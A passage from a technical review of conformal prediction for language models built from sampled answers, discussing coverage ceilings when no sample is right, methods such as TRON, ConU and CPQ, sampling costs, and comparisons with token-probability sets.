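Some of the sets are larger than necessary. PandaGPT-13B's most frequent answer was right on 86% of the MSVD questions, so returning that answer alone would have met the 81% target, but its sets held 2.21 answers on average. The same is true of five of the eight models on MUSIC-AVQA. This is probably because an accurate model needs few samples to produce a right answer, and with few samples the frequencies tie. On Video-MME, a score that also counts similar answers, as LofreeCP's does, reduced PandaGPT-7B's sets from 2.70 answers to 2.42 and its error from 18.1% to 16.8%.

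Wang and colleagues also muted random parts of the soundtrack on Video-MME. They report that sound made the two models they tested somewhat more accurate and more confident.

TRON's weak point is its first step, which requires a right answer among the samples for every calibration question. If the right answer has a 1% chance on each draw, 100 samples still miss it 37% of the time, and if the model never gives it, sampling never ends. Leaving such questions out limits the guarantee to new questions that the model can answer. It would be safer to keep them and record the number of samples needed as infinite. The method then works if such questions are rarer than the permitted error $\alpha$, but no number of samples is enough if they are more common.

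### When none of the samples is right

The sampling ceiling is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is right. Prediction sets made of sampled answers can't cover more than this share, whatever the score or threshold.

Some methods avoid the problem by assumption. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, score an answer by its frequency and by its similarity to the other answers:

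$$1 - \lambda F(y) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(y, y_k)\,F(y_k)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the distinct answers, $S$ is similarity in meaning, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With ten samples per question and a 90% target, coverage was between 90.2% and 100% for seven models on four datasets, and average set sizes ranged from 1.03 to 4.28. But ConU assumes that at least one of the ten samples is right for every calibration and test question. Llama-2-7B's single answers to medical exam questions were right 37.9% of the time, yet its sets had 100% coverage. That 100% probably describes only the questions that the model can get right within ten tries.

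Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had each model rephrase a question five ways and answer each version ten times, for 50 answers in all. The table shows how often at least one of them matched the reference answer, which is the upper limit on coverage for any prediction set built from those answers.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
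|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 67% | 73% | 63% |
| PopQA | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA | 37% | 34% | 21% |

Azizi set a 90% coverage target and kept test questions for which none of the sampled answers was right, which put a ceiling on coverage. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equaled that ceiling, so a looser threshold could not have improved it.

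Qwen3-8B's prediction sets on SimpleQA held only 1.77 answers on average, yet they missed the right answer on 63% of the questions. Their small size shows only that the model kept giving the same few answers, not that the questions were easy, as a short set would normally suggest.

A larger model raised the ceiling a little, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B over all the datasets, but Qwen3-32B still reached only 37% on SimpleQA. Using several models might not help much either, because they tend to fail on the same questions. On 81% of questions, a pair of models either both produced a right answer or both failed to, compared with 50% to 53% expected by chance. Azizi sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely ones, so a higher temperature might raise these ceilings somewhat.

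Azizi also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples would include a right answer. Average coverage was 0.74 on the questions the classifier accepted and 0.65 on all questions. Coverage was higher because the classifier selected somewhat easier questions, not because it raised coverage on any of them, and it was still well below 90%.

Azizi proves that coverage in the selected group lies between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the group with no right answer among the samples. Coverage averaged 74% with a 90% target, so $\rho$ averaged between 16% and 26%. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.67.

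### Feasible targets and unseen answers

A user can estimate the ceiling on coverage before choosing a target. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) count the calibration questions for which no sample is right and divide by $n+1$. They consider the result the lowest feasible error rate. If 20 of 99 calibration questions have no right sample, it is 20%. Their rule for setting the threshold is slightly stricter and requires 21%, but the difference becomes negligible with thousands of questions.

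The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, with 20 answers drawn per question. Coverage typically missed the target when the permitted error was below the lowest feasible error rate, and met it otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered that rate, though each additional sample helped less, while a stricter standard for accepting an answer as right raised it. The score for ranking answers partly uses token probabilities, so a text-only API would need a different score, but the feasibility check requires only text.

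In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) present CPQ, a method that can add an "everything else" label to the prediction set to cover every answer the model did not give. With this label, CPQ can reach any coverage target, even when the right answer is missing from the model's outputs. But users can't tell from a set with the label where the right answer is, so CPQ is designed to include it rarely.

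To decide when to use it, CPQ estimates the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimator, a classical tool in statistics, gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of samples and $N_1$ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. Suppose ten samples contain one answer six times, another twice, and two more once each. The estimated probability of unseen answers is then 2/10, or 20%. Noorani and colleagues also derive an estimate of how much this would fall with one more sample, $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ counts the answers that appeared exactly twice. Here it is 2 percentage points. CPQ stops sampling a question when the expected gain becomes too small, and so spends more of its budget on questions where new answers keep turning up.

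On 300 GSM8K maths problems with a 95% target, CPQ needed the "everything else" label in 16% of its sets, compared with 70% for CLM and 61% for a newer variant called SCOPE-Gen. All three used the same average number of samples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLM and SCOPE-Gen, because they were designed without the label and Noorani and colleagues had to add it.

CPQ estimates how likely the model is to give a new answer, which may have little to do with whether the right answer is missing. If an overconfident model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, $N_1$ is zero, and so is the estimated probability of unseen answers. CPQ's coverage guarantee still holds, because it calibrates the label's score on real questions. But the questions the model gets confidently wrong are the last to get the label. If they are more common than the permitted error rate, every set has to include the label.

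Azizi tested how well the Good–Turing estimate detects questions for which none of 50 sampled answers is right. Its AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.78 for a detector trained on labelled questions. Abstaining based on the estimate meant leaving 88% of questions unanswered, compared with 46% for the trained detector. Both methods met the 90% coverage target when justified abstentions counted as covered.

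### What the samples cost

With 500 calibration questions and 30 samples each, a user must generate 15,000 replies before building the first prediction set, and then 30 more for every new question. If the model reasons before answering, each reply includes the full reasoning. A user who switches to a new model must draw the calibration samples again.

Stopping early reduces the cost of repeated sampling. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* describes a rule that stops sampling once the order of the leading answers is clear. In tests that included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the rule cut API costs by about half without lowering coverage. Most of the saving should come from questions on which the model always gives the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

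### Does frequency cure miscalibration?

Frequency avoids two problems with token probabilities, since it merges different wordings of an answer and averages over many reasoning paths. But the frequencies still estimate the model's distribution of answers. If the model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer will make up about 95% of the samples. More samples only make this estimate more precise. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that instruction-tuned models often repeat a confident error when sampled again.

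Overconfidence also lowers the sampling ceiling. The overconfident model from earlier gave its four candidates probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, and they were right 70%, 22%, 5% and 3% of the time. Suppose these are now possible answers to open-ended questions, and the software draws 30 samples per question. The second answer then appears at least once on only 60% of the questions, the third on 36% and the fourth on 14%. The ceiling is

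$$0.70 + 0.22 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.36 + 0.03 \times 0.14 \approx 0.85$$

A 90% target therefore cannot be reached. If the model's probabilities matched its accuracy (0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03), 30 samples would give a ceiling of about 98%.

With access to the probabilities, the overconfident model reached 92% coverage with prediction sets of two answers. Even a probability of 0.03 shows which answer comes second, but 30 samples often don't. Raising the ceiling on coverage to 96% would take about 100 samples or a higher sampling temperature, which some APIs no longer let users set.

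Miscalibration can push the average coverage of sampled sets below the target, which it can't do to conformal sets over a fixed list of options. The rank argument still guarantees that the right answer's score is at or below the threshold often enough. But when the score and the threshold are both infinite, the right answer is missing from the set because the model never generated it.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification* overlooks this ceiling in a theorem stating that coverage holds for any model, even one that never gives a right answer. Its experiments are consistent with the ceiling. Coverage was at least 93% on questions the model could solve, and the paper attributes any shortfall to questions it couldn't.

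### Sampled sets against probability-based sets

Whether token probabilities or repeated sampling gives smaller prediction sets depends partly on the form of the answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models and found that methods that don't use logits tended to have smaller sets and coverage closer to the target, especially on open-ended questions. They had expected the opposite, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification* assumes that token probabilities give tighter sets where they are available, because they carry more information than sample counts.

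That average covers methods tested on different models, tasks and error rates, so it can't isolate the effect of sampling. Methods that leave out questions where every sampled answer is wrong would also look better than they are.

Wang and colleagues compared TRON with LAC on the same questions from MMLU. The table shows average set sizes.

| Model | LAC, token probabilities | TRON, 5 samples | TRON, 10 samples | TRON, 20 samples |
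|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.93 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 2.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.53 | 2.50 |

Ten samples were enough to match LAC, and 20 gave slightly smaller sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling is sounder because logits can be miscalibrated, but the result could also come from how they chose their questions. They kept only questions for which one of five samples was right, so TRON could safely drop any option the model never chose, while LAC had no such information. The filter also removed many of the confident errors on which sampling does worst. When the model replies with a single letter, sampling gives a noisy estimate of the token probability, so there is little reason to expect it to work better than the probability itself.

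The case for sampling is stronger when answers are free text, because the token probabilities of a single reply depend on its wording. It is also stronger when models reason before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that answer frequency was the better predictor of a model's mistakes in that setting, though the experiment didn't build prediction sets. Su and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did compare set sizes, but they used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, so their results don't establish which signal gives smaller sets for current reasoning models.
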